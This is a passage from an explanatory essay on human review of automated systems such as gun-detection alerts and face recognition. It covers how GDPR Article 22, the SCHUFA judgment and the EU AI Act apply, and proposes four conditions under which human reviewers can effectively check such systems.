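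This reply refutes the claim that human oversight is useless, but not Green's proposal. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and then submit both to the public for approval. The Swedish researchers could meet the second requirement. Baltimore County could have tried to meet it by staging false alerts before it connected 7,000 cameras, and might then have discovered that a principal could miss a cancellation. Green's test would take time and money, but it would do much less harm than letting the flaw go undiscovered until armed officers responded to a false alert.

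### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

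Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the lender that made the decision could not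 explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, claimed to have decided nothing.

The reasoning could matter for systems that act on people's bodies. If guards nearly always turned away anyone flagged by a company's face recognition software, the company might be unable to say that the guards made the decision. But the case was about a contract, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to cover guards' decisions.

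The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, has stricter rules for identifying people from their bodies. It bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent threat to life. Under Article 5(3), a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's match. These rules have applied since 2 February 2025.

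Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification more generally, including its use by private companies. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it. Countries may exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed it to 2 December 2027.

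The EU wrote all three provisions with decisions about people in mind, so they fit machines that act directly on a body unevenly.

| Rule | What it would probably cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A chain of food shops whose doors automatically refuse a listed customer | A spring gun, which processes no personal data |
| AI Act, Article 5(3) | An arrest that follows a live match on a police camera | A private shop's door |
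| AI Act, Article 14(5) | A barrier that closes when it recognises a passer-by from a watchlist | A passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be |

Neither of the AI Act's provisions would have covered the alert at Kenwood, because Omnilert's software detects guns and doesn't identify anyone. For the same reason, they wouldn't cover a car that measures its driver's alcohol level, or an ankle device whose wearer the authorities already know. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to a sentry gun on a border.

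The shop door in Portland would be a borderline case under Article 14(5). The Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, and Jacksons asked its customers to look up at a camera. If the rule applied, two people would have to confirm each match before the shop could refuse someone entry. A clerk working alone at three in the morning could not comply, so the shop would have to employ remote reviewers or let the person in.

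A weakness of Article 22 is that human intervention can come too late. Someone refused a loan can ask for intervention a week later and still get the money. For someone wearing the ankle device, a right to intervention after the shock would be nearly worthless unless the law also required a person to check beforehand. An implanted defibrillator would probably qualify for the explicit consent exception.

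The words "adverse legal effect" in Article 5(3) could also be hard to apply. An arrest clearly has such an effect. A police barrier that holds a misidentified person for thirty seconds affects the body immediately, but its legal effect is less obvious. A legislature that wanted to cover such machines could add physical force and confinement to the list.

### Four conditions for effective review

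A reviewer needs enough time to decide, and the system must wait for the decision. The staff in Baltimore County needed about two minutes, and the county could have held back every other message until they finished. Waiting is risky if the gun is real, since the shooting at Antioch lasted 17 seconds. But police officers usually take several minutes to arrive, so a two-minute check would lengthen a response that is already slow. Staff could also lock doors during the check, which would do little harm if the alarm was false.

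The reviewer also needs information that the software did not use. A single cropped image of a hand makes the software's suggestion hard to reject, while video from the previous minute might show a boy eating crisps. Asking reviewers to form an opinion before they see the software's category might help, but Holbrook's participants did that and still deferred to the software. Telling reviewers how often the software is wrong, and in what kinds of cases, would probably be more useful.

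A reviewer must have the authority to cancel an alert, and the cancellation must bind everyone who received the alert. At Kenwood, cancelling the alert should have removed the picture from every phone and replaced it with the word "cancelled". Anyone who still believed there was a gun could have called the safety office, which could have reopened the case. Cancelling an alert must also be as easy as approving it. If a reviewer has to write a report for each cancellation but can approve an alert with one tap, Beck's experiment suggests that more false alerts will get through.

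Finally, the reviewer should record a reason, which can be as short as "Crisp packet, no gun." If the principal had seen those words in the cancellation, she would have had no reason to call anyone. If the officers had seen them, they could have asked Allen to show them the packet instead of pointing guns at him. The inspector general could also have compared the reviewers' reasons across thousands of alerts to see whether some students triggered more false alarms than others.

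Records can also reveal reviewers who have stopped looking, but a supervisor can't tell from perfect agreement alone whether the software is excellent or the reviewer isn't checking. Airports test their screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and counting how many the screeners catch. A school district could test its reviewers in the same way by adding old pictures of guns and crisp packets to their queue, provided that the test alerts went to nobody else.
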